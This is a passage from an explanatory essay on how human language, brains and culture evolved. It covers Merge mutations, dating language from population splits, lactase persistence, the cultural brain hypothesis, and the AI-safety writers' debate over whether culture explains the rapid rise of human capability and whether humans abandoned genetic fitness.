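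The average benefit of 1/30 is the least certain number in this calculation. It comes from a small set of experiments on viruses, although de Boer and colleagues rounded it up to avoid a bias against large mutations. If the average were 10%, one helpful mutation in about 22,000 would have an advantage of at least 100%. The result depends even more on the advantage assumed for Merge. If Merge gave an advantage of only 10% and the average benefit stayed at 1/30, one helpful mutation in 20 would be large enough, and a single step would not be surprising.

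The analysis therefore refutes the claim that there was too little time for more than one mutation, but it does not show that several mutations produced Merge. It also does not affect Berwick and Chomsky's other argument, that half of Merge is impossible, because that argument is about grammar rather than population genetics.

Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that evolution can be fast, citing the beaks of Galápagos finches, insects' resistance to pesticides, and adults' ability to digest milk. These examples show that natural selection can change a population quickly, but not that it can produce a new mental operation in one step. A mutation that lets adults digest milk only prolongs an ability infants already have.

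Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, dispute the inference that an indivisible operation must have come from a single mutation. Boeckx is also one of de Boer's co-authors, so the two criticisms are not entirely independent, but the objection is sound. An ability can appear suddenly after a long series of small changes, as when a child's muscles and balance improve for months before the child first walks. Earlier mutations might have spread because they improved memory or planning, and a later one might then have made Merge possible. Berwick and Chomsky accept that language as a whole evolved in many steps, so the disagreement is about the last step.

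### Dating language from population splits

The ability to learn language appears to be the same in all living populations. A child born in England and raised in northern Alaska would learn the local Inuit language as easily as the other children there. Bolhuis and colleagues see this uniformity as a sign that the ability is recent. But an old trait can also stay the same if natural selection removes harmful changes to it, so uniformity alone is weak evidence of the ability's age.

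Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, use a population split to estimate the latest date at which the capacity for language could have arisen. Geneticists broadly agree that the first lasting split among living populations separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Both branches have full language today. Miyagawa and colleagues infer that their common ancestors already had the capacity for language, because otherwise we would expect to find a population without language or with a very different kind of communication.

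To date the split, Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023, each of which gave a range of dates. The older ends of these ranges varied from 210,000 to 110,000 years ago, and the younger ends from 178,000 to 53,000. They took medians and estimated that the split happened about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000 years. Studies of DNA inherited only from mothers gave a median of 110,000 years ago, and studies of the Y chromosome gave 138,000. A median is a reasonable summary of such different results, but it cannot remove errors that the studies share.

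The inference from the split to language is weaker than the date of the split. Populations that split can later meet and have children together. A mutation for language could therefore have arisen in one branch after the split and spread to the other, leaving every population today with language.

The greater the mutation's advantage, the easier this would be. According to de Boer's approximation, a single copy with a 10% advantage has a 9% chance of taking over a population it enters. If eight people brought in one copy each, the chance would be slightly better than even. Berwick and Chomsky's hypothesis makes such a spread particularly likely, because someone who used Merge for private thought would benefit even if nobody else had it. If language was mainly useful for communication, as Miyagawa and colleagues emphasise, a lone carrier would benefit much less and their inference would be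 safer.

In Klein's version, a late mutation would have had to spread the same way. *What is human language, when did it evolve* objects that people had already left Africa by about 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how a new capacity for language could have reached all of them. Some researchers date the main migration later, which leaves slightly more time, but the mutation would still have had to reach both the Khoisan and the ancestors of the first Australians, and there is no sign in the genome that it did.

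The capacity for language could also be much older than 135,000 years. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue from genetics, fossils, archaeology and linguistics that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language, which would make language at least half a million years old. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that ears and throats suited to speech do not prove that anyone used them for language, and that people could have learned to make stone tools by imitation. These objections make the case for Neanderthal language uncertain, but they do not show that Neanderthals lacked it.

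Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered the spread of symbolic behaviour about 100,000 years ago. But 35,000 years is a long gap between a trigger and its effect, and growing contact between groups could explain the change. Other supporters of a language mutation have also moved its date back. *No Country for Oldowan Men*, for example, describes a possible scenario in which the mutation or mutations occurred between 200,000 and 130,000 years ago. Earlier dates fit the genetic evidence better but make it harder to attribute a burst of innovation 50,000 years ago to the mutation.

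### Did languages evolve culturally?

Language need not have appeared at the same time as a brain that could learn it. Many researchers of cultural evolution think that people built up vocabulary and grammar over generations, as they did bows and kayaks. On this view, early languages might have had a few hundred words and little grammar, even if their speakers could have learned a modern language as children.

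Grammar can develop without anybody planning it. The English phrase "going to" once described only movement, as in "I am going to the market". People then used it for intentions, and later to mark the future even when no movement or intention was involved, as in "It is going to rain". Children also make languages more regular as they learn them. A rule that covers hundreds of words is easier to learn than hundreds of exceptions, so it is more likely to survive. Successive groups of children who learned Nicaraguan Sign Language seem to have reshaped it in this way within a few decades.

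Languages also change too fast for genes to adapt to most of their details. Latin turned into French, Spanish and Italian in well under 2,000 years, or about 80 generations. A mutation that helped children learn a particular Latin ending would have stopped being useful before it could spread widely. Natural selection could still favour abilities that help with any language, such as a good memory for sequences or precise control of the voice.

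Cultural evolution cannot be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees taught to sign do not combine signs the way children do, and great apes cannot imitate new sounds as humans and songbirds can. The Nicaraguan children had modern human brains, so their progress does not show how language began among people whose brains may have been different. No known language preserves an early stage, since every language that linguists have studied has a rich grammar.

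But if grammar accumulates, much less of it needs a genetic explanation. Merge might still be innate, or people might use a more general ability to nest one thing inside another, as in planning a task with several parts. A long delay between the capacity for language and the first languages as expressive as ours would also be unsurprising.

### Which genetic explanations remain open?

The language mutation Klein proposed is the least likely of the main explanations. Defending it would require finding a genetic change that spread to every living population after about 50,000 years ago, even though those populations were already far apart. None of the candidate changes meets that requirement.

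The mutation Berwick and Chomsky propose could have occurred more than 135,000 years ago without conflicting with the genetic dates. The main problems with their proposal are that nobody has identified the mutation and that their argument from a shortage of time fails. If the mutation was that old, it came long before the burst of new tools and ornaments about 50,000 years ago, so something else must explain the burst's timing.

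Several changes with moderate or small effects are more plausible. According to *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?*, just under 100 amino-acid changes and around 30,000 changes outside the protein-coding parts of genes separate nearly all living people from Neanderthals and their relatives. Most of the 30,000 probably do nothing, but some may alter when or where a gene is active. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* suggests that several such changes, each with a fairly subtle effect, may together have made spoken language possible. This idea is hard to refute, because ruling out any one gene leaves thousands of others.

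Important changes may also have occurred before the Neanderthal line separated. Comparing human and Neanderthal DNA cannot reveal them, because both groups would have inherited them.

Larger genetic databases could narrow the possibilities. The most useful volunteers would be people with two copies of the older version of a gene, because they would have no modern copy to compensate. If they spoke normally, researchers could conclude that the modern change isn't essential for language, as they already can for *TKTL1*. Detecting a change that made language slightly easier to learn would be much harder and would require far more carriers than the UK Biobank contains.

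## Did culture reshape human genes and brains?

Dairy farming gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults, and the genetic change that followed is the clearest case of culture altering human genes. Cooking probably affected human teeth and guts too, but the evidence is less direct, partly because nobody knows when people began to use fire regularly. Culture may also have helped larger brains evolve. Computer models show how this could have happened, although some researchers give more weight to competition between people or to the difficulty of getting food. If brains and culture each helped the other grow, perhaps neither alone explains the rise in human capability.

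### Milk

Milk contains a sugar, lactose, which infants digest with an enzyme called lactase. Like other mammals, most humans make much less lactase after early childhood, and adults without it can get diarrhoea and a swollen belly if they drink a lot of milk. People with lactase persistence keep making the enzyme all their lives. Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues (2014), in *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, attribute most lactase persistence in Europe to a change in a single DNA letter near the lactase gene. One copy of this variant is enough. Other mutations with the same effect arose elsewhere, so at least five populations evolved the trait independently, which would be very unlikely if it had given them no advantage.

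Either people took up dairying because they already had the gene variant that lets adults digest milk, or dairying came first and made the variant useful. Ancient DNA helps decide between these because it shows how common the variant was at a known date. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, report that the European variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. But some early farmers already used milk. *4000 years of human dietary evolution in central Germany* describes traces of milk fat in early European pottery, and food residues on strainers from Polish settlements of about 5400 to 4800 BC. The variant became common much later, between 3000 BC and AD 1200 according to *Discoveries and advances in plant and animal genomics*. People therefore seem to have used milk for about 2,000 years before many adults could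 digest it fresh.

People who could not digest lactose as adults could still consume dairy by making cheese or yoghurt. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that much of the lactose in milk drains away with the whey during cheesemaking, and that fermentation reduces the lactose in yoghurt. This cultural solution came before the genetic one. But not every farming community used it. Researchers examined 87 early vessels from four German sites and found traces of dairy products in only one, a strainer.

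The dates give a rough idea of how strong natural selection must have been. Suppose the variant rose from 1% of all copies of the gene to 50% between 3000 BC and AD 1200, or about 168 generations. Since one copy is enough, carriers would have needed about 3% more surviving children than other people in every generation. If most of the rise took half that time, they would have needed nearly 7% more. Even the lower figure is a large advantage for a single mutation. Fresh milk must have offered something that cheese did not, perhaps a clean drink or the energy in the lactose.

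*Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) describes dairying and lactase persistence as traits that spread together. But ancient DNA suggests that dairying started spreading long before lactase persistence did, as we would expect if culture changes faster than genes. Humans take two or three decades to pass on their genes, but they can pass on information seconds after learning it.

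### Cooking, guts and teeth

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of their energy, according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*. The expensive-tissue hypothesis holds that our ancestors had enough energy for larger brains because their guts, which also use a lot of energy, became smaller. A small gut requires food that is rich and easy to digest. *Through Time and Across Traits* notes that the hypothesis explains how the body could fuel a larger brain, but not what made a larger brain useful.

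Cooking is one way to get more out of food. In 1999 the anthropologist Richard Wrangham and his colleagues proposed that people began to cook nearly two million years ago, and that cooked food explains why *Homo erectus* had smaller teeth than earlier species. But good evidence of fire is much more recent. *A model for brain life history evolution* dates the evidence for control of fire to between 1.5 million and 130,000 years ago, with more certain evidence in younger layers. Richerson and Boyd cite a waterlogged site where, about 780,000 years ago, people seem to have eaten plants that needed cooking. Older traces are hard to interpret because wildfires also burn bones and soil.

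Early cooks may have left few traces, or something else may have made small teeth and guts possible first. Stone tools are a plausible alternative, since people can slice meat and pound roots with them, and there is evidence from Kenya that they did so 1.5 million years ago. Guts do not fossilise, so researchers have to infer their size from the shape of the skeleton. The case for cooking lacks the known genetic variant and the reliable order of events that make the case for milk convincing.

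The direct effects of diet are also easy to mistake for genetic change. Waring and Wood cite research suggesting that softer food altered the human bite, making sounds such as "f" and "v" easier to pronounce. They treat this as a case where genes had limited what languages could sound like. But chewing affects how teeth wear and jaws grow during a person's life, so softer food could have changed people's bites without changing their genes.

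### How knowledge could pay for a larger brain

Large brains also make birth harder and take longer to develop. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argue that every species has a "grey ceiling", a brain size at which mothers would reproduce so slowly that the population might die out. Richerson and Boyd think humans got past the ceiling that limits other apes because they had better tools and because other people helped mothers feed their children.

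Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues simulate a similar idea in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They propose that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals that know nothing and learn only by themselves. It runs for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years of human evolution. Animals inherit their brain size, how often they learn socially, how often they learn from adults other than their parent, and how well they pick out the most knowledgeable adults.

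An animal with a brain of size *b* and no knowledge has a *b*²/10,000 chance of dying before it can reproduce. That chance is 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, but an animal can't know more than its brain can hold.

Copying is useless at first because there is nothing worth copying. Once some animals have worked things out for themselves, others can learn from them more cheaply, and lucky mistakes in copying add new knowledge. Better-informed groups can support more members, so there is more to learn and it becomes worthwhile to have a larger brain and a longer period of learning. The larger brains then hold still more knowledge. This feedback seldom got going in the simulation. Besides accurate copying, it depended on three conditions:

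- **Capable ancestors.** If animals are poor at learning alone, they produce little for others to copy. If they are very good at it, they have little reason to copy.
- **An environment where knowledge pays.** A little know-how has to bring enough food or safety to cover the cost of the brain that holds it.
- **Reproduction that is fairly evenly shared.** When the best-informed animals have nearly all the offspring, brains grow quickly at first, but the population loses the variety it needs to switch to social learning, and it often dies out.

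*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also found, in a separate simulation, that such feedback was possible. It was more likely when some learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

Muthukrishna's team treated each run of their simulation as a species and compared the results with data on real primates. The table shows correlations, where 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means one trait falls as the other rises.

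| Traits compared | Simulated species that learn mostly from others | Simulated species that learn mostly alone | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The first two rows fit fairly well, although the correlation of 0.69 falls to 0.36 after researchers allow for how closely the primates are related. The last two rows fit badly. The simulated correlations with the juvenile period are much weaker than the real ones, and they are positive only because of species that learn almost everything from others, as humans do. Both correlations are close to zero among simulated species with a moderate amount of social learning, a group meant to resemble chimpanzees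 and capuchins. Part of the mismatch may arise because the simulation represents something closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period.

### Outwitting rivals or finding food?

Other explanations also predict that brain size and group size are correlated. According to the Machiavellian-intelligence hypothesis, large brains evolved because they helped animals to form alliances, deceive rivals and avoid being deceived. As some animals become more cunning, selection favours greater cunning in the others, so this too could produce runaway growth in brain size. A broader version, the social brain hypothesis, emphasises the mental demands of living in a large group. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* describes an analysis in which predators lead primates to live in larger groups, and larger groups then favour larger brains.

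Correlations across living species cannot easily separate these explanations. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that animals whose brains grew for some other reason might then be able to live in larger groups. The correlations are also inconsistent. Alex DeCasien and colleagues concluded in 2017 that diet, but not sociality, predicts brain size in primates, while Mark Grabowski and colleagues concluded in 2023 that both matter.

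In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to calculate which conditions would produce a brain of human size. Their model follows how a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, using measurements of how much energy brain tissue needs. Her brain supports skills for getting energy, which she may use alone against the environment, with a partner against the environment, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

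Simulated adults came closest to real human brain and body sizes when 60% of the challenges they faced were ecological, 30% were cooperative, 10% were contests between groups, and none were contests between individuals. In an ecological challenge, an individual faces the environment alone. These percentages do not measure how early humans spent their time, and they do not mean that cooperation caused 30% of brain growth. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because someone with a skilled partner needs less skill of her own. Competition can start an arms race in brain size, but human-sized brains then take too much energy to sustain.

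In the energy model, hard-to-get food led to human-sized brains only when learning kept bringing in more energy even for people who were already skilled. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) suggests that these continued gains could come from cumulative culture, because a skilled person can go on learning from what the population knows. The model does not simulate culture, so this is only an interpretation. If it is right, the model supports the cultural brain hypothesis more than its emphasis on ecology suggests.

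The 2024 version of the model also implies that natural selection may never have favoured large brains directly. In it, selection acts only on the number of mature egg follicles, which determines fertility. Brains evolve to be larger because, when food is hard to get and learning keeps bringing benefits, inherited changes that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the large human brain as a by-product, though a useful one. But the model assumes that everyone has the same chance of surviving, whatever their brain size. Anyone who thinks that knowledge kept people alive will reject that assumption, and the result may not hold without it. Some of the simulated histories are also unrealistic. Brain size in *Homo habilis*, for instance, swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

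Richerson and Boyd consider the debate between social and ecological explanations "somewhat misbegotten", because people get their food by social means. A hunter who learns tracking from an uncle and shares the meat uses his brain for both social and ecological purposes.

### Have brains shrunk since the Ice Age?

Some researchers claim that human brains have become smaller in the last 10,000 to 20,000 years. The claim is disputed, and it is hard to test because the measured average depends on which skulls have survived and how many belonged to men. People's bodies also became smaller, so brains may have shrunk only in proportion.

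Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that their model could reconcile the decline, if it is real, with the cultural brain hypothesis, even though knowledge was growing quickly at the time. When social learners replace animals that learn alone, brains shrink for a while, because copying is a more efficient way to get the same knowledge. But humans had depended on social learning for hundreds of thousands of years by then, so it is unclear why this would happen so late. A hypothesis that can explain both growing and shrinking brains also gains little support from either unless it predicts when each should occur. González-Forero's model produces a decline too, but of only about 20 grams and roughly 180,000 years ago.

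### Which came first?

A simple calculation shows why feedback makes it hard to divide the credit between brains and culture. Let *B* stand for the brain's capacity and *C* for the stock of knowledge, and suppose that each grows at a rate that depends on the other:

d*B*/d*t* = *aC* and d*C*/d*t* = *bB*

Brains and knowledge then both eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(*ab*). If *a* is zero, so that knowledge has no effect on brains, brains stay the same and knowledge grows linearly. If *b* is zero, so that brains have no effect on knowledge, knowledge stays the same and brains grow linearly. The acceleration needs both effects, so it makes no sense to say that brains caused, for example, 40% of it.

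The calculation also shows that feedback can make it hard to tell from later figures alone which trait had the head start. Suppose that *a* and *b* are equal, and that one population starts with 3 units of brain capacity and 1 of knowledge, while another starts with 1 and 3. By the time each total has grown about sevenfold, brain capacity and knowledge differ by less than 2% in both populations. Real brains cannot keep growing like this, because birth and energy limit their size, but the same problem arises whenever two traits have reinforced each other for a long time.

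*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* used a resource-sharing game to test whether children use their skill at understanding other people to exploit a partner or to learn from one. The children tended to use it to learn, even to their own disadvantage. This is evidence of what the skill is useful for now, but it may have evolved first for outwitting rivals and become useful for learning later, a possibility that Muthukrishna and colleagues accept. Similarly, the large gap between toddlers and chimpanzees in social learning could be a result of cumulative culture as much as its cause.

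What started the feedback is a separate question that could have a definite answer. Muthukrishna and colleagues speculate that as African forests gave way to savannah, food became harder to get and large brains harder to maintain, which made it more valuable to learn from others with little effort. Richerson and Boyd suggest that an increasingly variable climate favoured culture because culture can adapt faster than genes. Either change could have set off the growth of both brains and culture without a mutation that suddenly made people cleverer. But fossils and tools from that period are too scarce for researchers to establish the order of events, as they have for milk using ancient DNA.

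## Did human capability escape natural selection through better learning or through culture?

Culture explains how human capability could grow much faster than genes change, because each generation could start from what earlier ones had learned. Why this happened only in humans is less clear. Supporters of the inner-loop account think brains first had to become general enough learners, while Quintin Pope thinks brains mainly lacked a way to keep what they learned. Other critics suspect that a particular discovery, such as language, was responsible. The dispute also concerns values, because culture can spread habits that natural selection works against, such as having few children.

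### What the inner-loop account claims

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares points out that people reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection against bad rocket engineers. Natural selection had shaped human brains for life as foragers, and the same brains could also do rocketry. He also argues that capability rose abruptly when humans appeared. For example, humans with machines fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more.

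In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. He thinks this core works in many fields because in all of them, the results of acting on a mistaken belief can correct it. For example, a hunter who is wrong about where deer drink finds no deer, and an engineer who is wrong about fuel loses the rocket. Yudkowsky describes the rise of modern humans as a 50,000-year takeoff, which is very fast compared with natural selection. The archaeological record suggests an earlier start, but even 600,000 years is a short time for natural selection.

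Both Soares and Pope acknowledge culture's role. Soares writes elsewhere that the explosion of technological knowledge "accumulated in our culture rather than our genes", and that culture and textbooks hold many modern abilities. He also mentions the objection that humans pulled ahead simply because they invented culture, but does not argue the point there. His disagreement with Pope is therefore about what changed just before the surge. In the inner-loop account, brains became able to learn almost anything, and the results accumulated in culture. In Pope's account, brains were already learning far faster than genes could change, but most of what each individual learned was lost when that individual died.

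### Pope's argument and estimate

Pope builds his case in five steps:

1. Animals learn all their lives, and a brain learns much faster than natural selection changes genes.
2. Without culture, a generation's learning dies with it. Only genes carry information forward, so the species improves at the speed of natural selection.
3. The brains of human ancestors got better gradually as they grew or became more efficient.
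4. Culture then let each generation pass on part of what it had learned, so knowledge could build up at a speed set by brains.
5. The surge came from removing this bottleneck and needs no sudden improvement in the brain to explain it.

To show how large the effect could be, Pope supposes that a brain makes two small changes, or updates, every second for a generation of 20 years. That gives

2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

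in the time natural selection takes to make one step. If only one in 10,000 of them adds something lasting to culture, about 126,000 remain, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. The conclusion seems to survive much more pessimistic assumptions. With one update in a million, more than 1,200 would still remain for each genetic step.

But the calculation compares very different things. One brain update might slightly change how someone balances on ice, while one generation of natural selection acts on every member of a population over a whole lifetime and can change how common many genes are at once. Most of what a person learns is either useless to others, such as where she left her knife, or something they all learn anyway, such as how to walk. Nobody has measured what share of learning survives, so one in 10,000 is only an illustration.

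The same arithmetic would predict a surge in chimpanzee capability. At two updates a second for 15 years, a chimpanzee's brain makes about 950 million updates. If one in 10,000 added something lasting, chimpanzee culture would outpace chimpanzee genes by nearly 100,000 to one. This has not happened, so the share of updates that lasts must be much smaller in chimpanzees than in humans. Pope's estimate assumes a share for humans but does not explain why it became so large.

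Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, makes a related criticism in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He argues that for progress, people must produce ideas, pass them on, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explains transmission but neglects selection and open-ended accumulation. If people passed on mistakes as readily as improvements, better transmission would spread more of both.

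Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics without receiving any new information, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. Individual intelligence therefore has a role within culture. But people can also select ideas by their results, as participants in the wheel experiments did when they kept the faster settings. Good judgement may therefore have sped up cultural accumulation without having started it.

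### Why would such a large gain go unused?

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, wrote a response after Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He calls Pope's account of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong, because many animals pass on information outside their genes. Young animals learn from their parents through teaching or imitation, mothers transmit microbes and hormonal signals, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. He argues that if passing on learned information is so useful, natural selection should have exploited it long ago, so it is odd that such a large gain was still available to humans.

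The premise about animals has good support. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures, parents' other effects on their young, and epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes work without changes in the DNA sequence. It concludes that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024) gives the example of humpback whales, whose songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. So the second step of Pope's argument is false if it means that other animals lose everything they learn.

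Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, which Kulveit takes as a sign that monkeys have ample capacity for learning by imitation. That is a big inference to draw from the activity of cells. The capuchin monkeys that Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box did not imitate each other as the children did, so mirror neurons are evidently not enough for the kind of copying that culture requires.

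Natural selection might also leave a large gain unused because the first steps toward it bring too little benefit. As in Muthukrishna's simulations, an animal that is slightly better at copying gains little while others know nothing worth copying, and its brain still needs more energy. Natural selection can't favor better copying for benefits that would only come later. This answers part of Kulveit's puzzle, but it makes the conditions that got humans past this early stage more important than Pope's argument suggests.

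### More information or a second evolution?

Kulveit proposes instead that culture started a second evolutionary search. Ideas and practices vary, people copy some more than others, and the successful ones spread. Many brains take part at once, and a practice can outlive everyone who knows it. He thinks humans gained fire, language, and specialisation and trade through this search, and that each brought large benefits.

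He describes the start of this process with *R*, which epidemiologists use for the average number of people each infected person infects. For a practice, *R* is the average number of people who learn it from each person who knows it. If a toolmaker has three apprentices and 30% of them master the craft, *R* is 0.9 and the craft will die out. If 40% master it, *R* is 1.2 and the craft can spread. A small improvement in teaching can therefore determine whether a practice disappears or becomes common.

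On this view, the rise in human capability may have depended on someone making a useful discovery, rather than on people becoming able to pass on more information. Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, can cast a spell that makes them 50% fitter. Human ancestors might have been able to pass on far more information than that for a very long time before somebody stumbled on the right string. The change would then have been sudden, without any improvement in their brains or their ability to copy.

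The story shows that a bottleneck in transmission is not the only possible cause of a surge in capability. It is less useful as an account of what happened, because no single technique is known to have had such an effect. Fire is the closest candidate, but the dates for its regular use are too uncertain to connect it with a surge. Stone tools seem to have become more complex gradually or in small jumps, which fits a series of modest discoveries better than a single powerful one.

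Kulveit's last objection is that later evolution has obscured what triggered the rise in human capability. By his estimate, genes have been adapting to life with culture for about ten thousand generations, so children's exceptional ability to learn from others might be a result of culture rather than what started it. He compares treating this ability as the trigger to studying chihuahuas and concluding that their wolf ancestors must have been unusually loyal and harmless. This is his best point, and it also applies to the inner-loop account, because the modern brain's ability to learn almost anything may have evolved over the long period in which there was more and more to learn.

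### Saturation and thresholds

Pope replied that the other channels are saturated. A young animal may learn a lot from its mother, but its own young will learn about the same amount from it, so the advantage over what genes alone would provide does not grow from one generation to the next. Human culture can pass on more with each generation, so learning can affect how fast a population improves as well as how well it does at any one time.

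A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how a channel could become saturated. Let *K* be a population's stock of knowledge. Each generation keeps a share *f* of it, works out *a* units from scratch, and develops a further *b* units for every unit it inherited:

*K* in the next generation = (*f* + *b*) × *K* + *a*

If *f* + *b* is less than 1, the stock levels off at *a*/(1 − *f* − *b*), where losses equal gains. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.05.

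| Share of knowledge kept (*f*) | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | Levels off at 200 units |
| 0.94 | Levels off at 1,000 units |
| 0.96 | Never levels off, and eventually grows by about 1% a generation |

An animal that gets better at learning alone increases *a*, which raises the level at which knowledge stops growing but can't remove the limit. Doubling *a* in the first row raises the limit from 200 units to 400. Knowledge keeps growing only if the population loses less of what it inherits or builds more on it. Better brains can help with both, and so can better teaching, larger groups or writing. In this model, whether brains became better at using other people's knowledge therefore matters more than whether they improved in general.

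The model also shows that small, gradual changes in the brain could produce a large change in the long run, as Pope's argument requires. But it gives Kulveit some support too, because the stock levels off even though nothing limits how much a generation could pass on. This is close to his reply to Pope that animals' channels are not full, and that animals transmit no more because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. He added that there is no reason to assume the first humans with culture were much better at transmitting information than other species.

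Pope replied that he had not set out to explain why humans in particular crossed the threshold. He mainly claimed that fast-learning brains were necessary for the surge, and that other things, such as a suitable environment and a habit of paying attention to each other, might also have been necessary. Kulveit objected that this version is more likely to be true but much vaguer, and asked whether the energy stored in wood would count if any untapped resource does. The narrower claim is still useful because it explains the speed of the surge, but it leaves open whether something else had to change abruptly before that speed was possible.

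Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, proposed language as the missing condition. He argues that a population has to pass on enough new knowledge to outweigh what it loses when people die, and that only language can carry much general knowledge about the world. A girl can learn to dig tubers by watching her grandmother, but the grandmother needs language to explain where people found water in a drought 40 years ago. In the model above, language could raise both the share of knowledge that survives and the rate at which people build on it.

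Kulveit responded that this supports his side, because symbolic language is a new way of encoding information and could have increased what people passed on as abruptly as a modem increases what a telephone line can carry. He also thought that wild apes might benefit from being taught to sign. However, apes that have learned signs do not combine them as children do, which suggests that their brains are part of the obstacle. The dates are a problem for any simple version of Cannell's idea, because toolmaking skills may have begun to accumulate before anyone could speak. If so, language sped up a process that had already started.

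### Have humans abandoned genetic fitness?

The inner-loop account also claims that people do not have spreading their genes as a goal. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well a person's genes spread, through that person's own children and through relatives who carry the same genes. Soares argues that natural selection favoured apes whose behaviour increased this measure, but did not make them want to increase it. They wanted food and sex. Their descendants still wanted food and sex after becoming clever enough to understand fitness, and they invented condoms. Byrnes adds that if people really wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

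Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects that fitness was never a goal. Saying that evolution "optimized" humans for fitness is shorthand for saying that some traits spread because the people who had them left more descendants. The objection is correct, but it leaves unexplained why traits that once led people to have many surviving children now lead many people to have one or none.

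One explanation is that culture changed what people could choose, while their brains and desires stayed the same. Byrnes illustrates this with a fictional designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and gives them drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. These drives work well in Africa at that time. When Ev comes back today, people still have them, but they also have ice cream, video games and the contraceptive pill. People even use drugs to change drives they dislike, such as hunger. Natural selection shaped the drives before these inventions existed, so it could not test the drives against them.

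Pope argues that people alive today grew up in modern surroundings, which trained their brains differently from the start. They did not learn their habits in the ancestral environment and then carry them into the modern one, so he thinks it is misleading to treat modern behaviour as a trained system going wrong in an unfamiliar place.

But new options do not fully account for small families. Cannell notes that some forms of contraception are thousands of years old, so people could limit births to some extent long before the average family became small. They also needed a reason to, and ideas about how many children to have come partly from tradition. Yudkowsky himself writes that humans came to be "programmed a lot more by cultural evolution".

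Traditions can spread in ways that genes cannot. Suppose couples who believe in small families have 1.5 children on average, or 0.75 per parent. A gene with this effect would have only about 6% as many carriers after ten generations. The number of believers can stay the same if all the children adopt the belief and every four believers also persuade one outsider. Teachers, friends and television can easily do that. Natural selection still acts on people's genes, but it has much less control over a belief they can learn from someone other than a parent.

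Most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population stable, as Byrnes notes. This is good evidence that selection now constrains traditions less. It is much weaker evidence that selection constrains brains less, because birth rates fell too quickly for genetic change to be the main cause, and communities with similar genes but different traditions can have very different birth rates. The Amish, for example, have large families, but the growth of a community like theirs also depends on how many children stay. If each couple has six children, the community triples in a generation if they all stay but does not grow if two thirds leave.

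Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks humans have not departed from fitness at all. There are about 8 billion humans and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so by population humans have done tens of thousands of times better than their closest relatives. He argues that what people consciously want doesn't matter if the outcome is so many copies of human genes. He adds that if cleverness usually led a species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out. That inference is weak, since there may have been no earlier species clever enough to build any.

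Critics replied that Cannell was wrong to count population size, because natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whatever happens to the total. If a gene helps its carriers have slightly more young than others, but each copy slightly reduces how many young everyone has, the gene will take over even as the population shrinks. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

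Cannell is right that culture, mainly through farming and medicine, has so far greatly multiplied human genes. But a large population does not show that its members still do what would spread their genes, and Soares's claim is about what people want. The two claims are compatible because farming and medicine increased the population before small families became common. The same accumulating culture made both the population growth and the small families possible.

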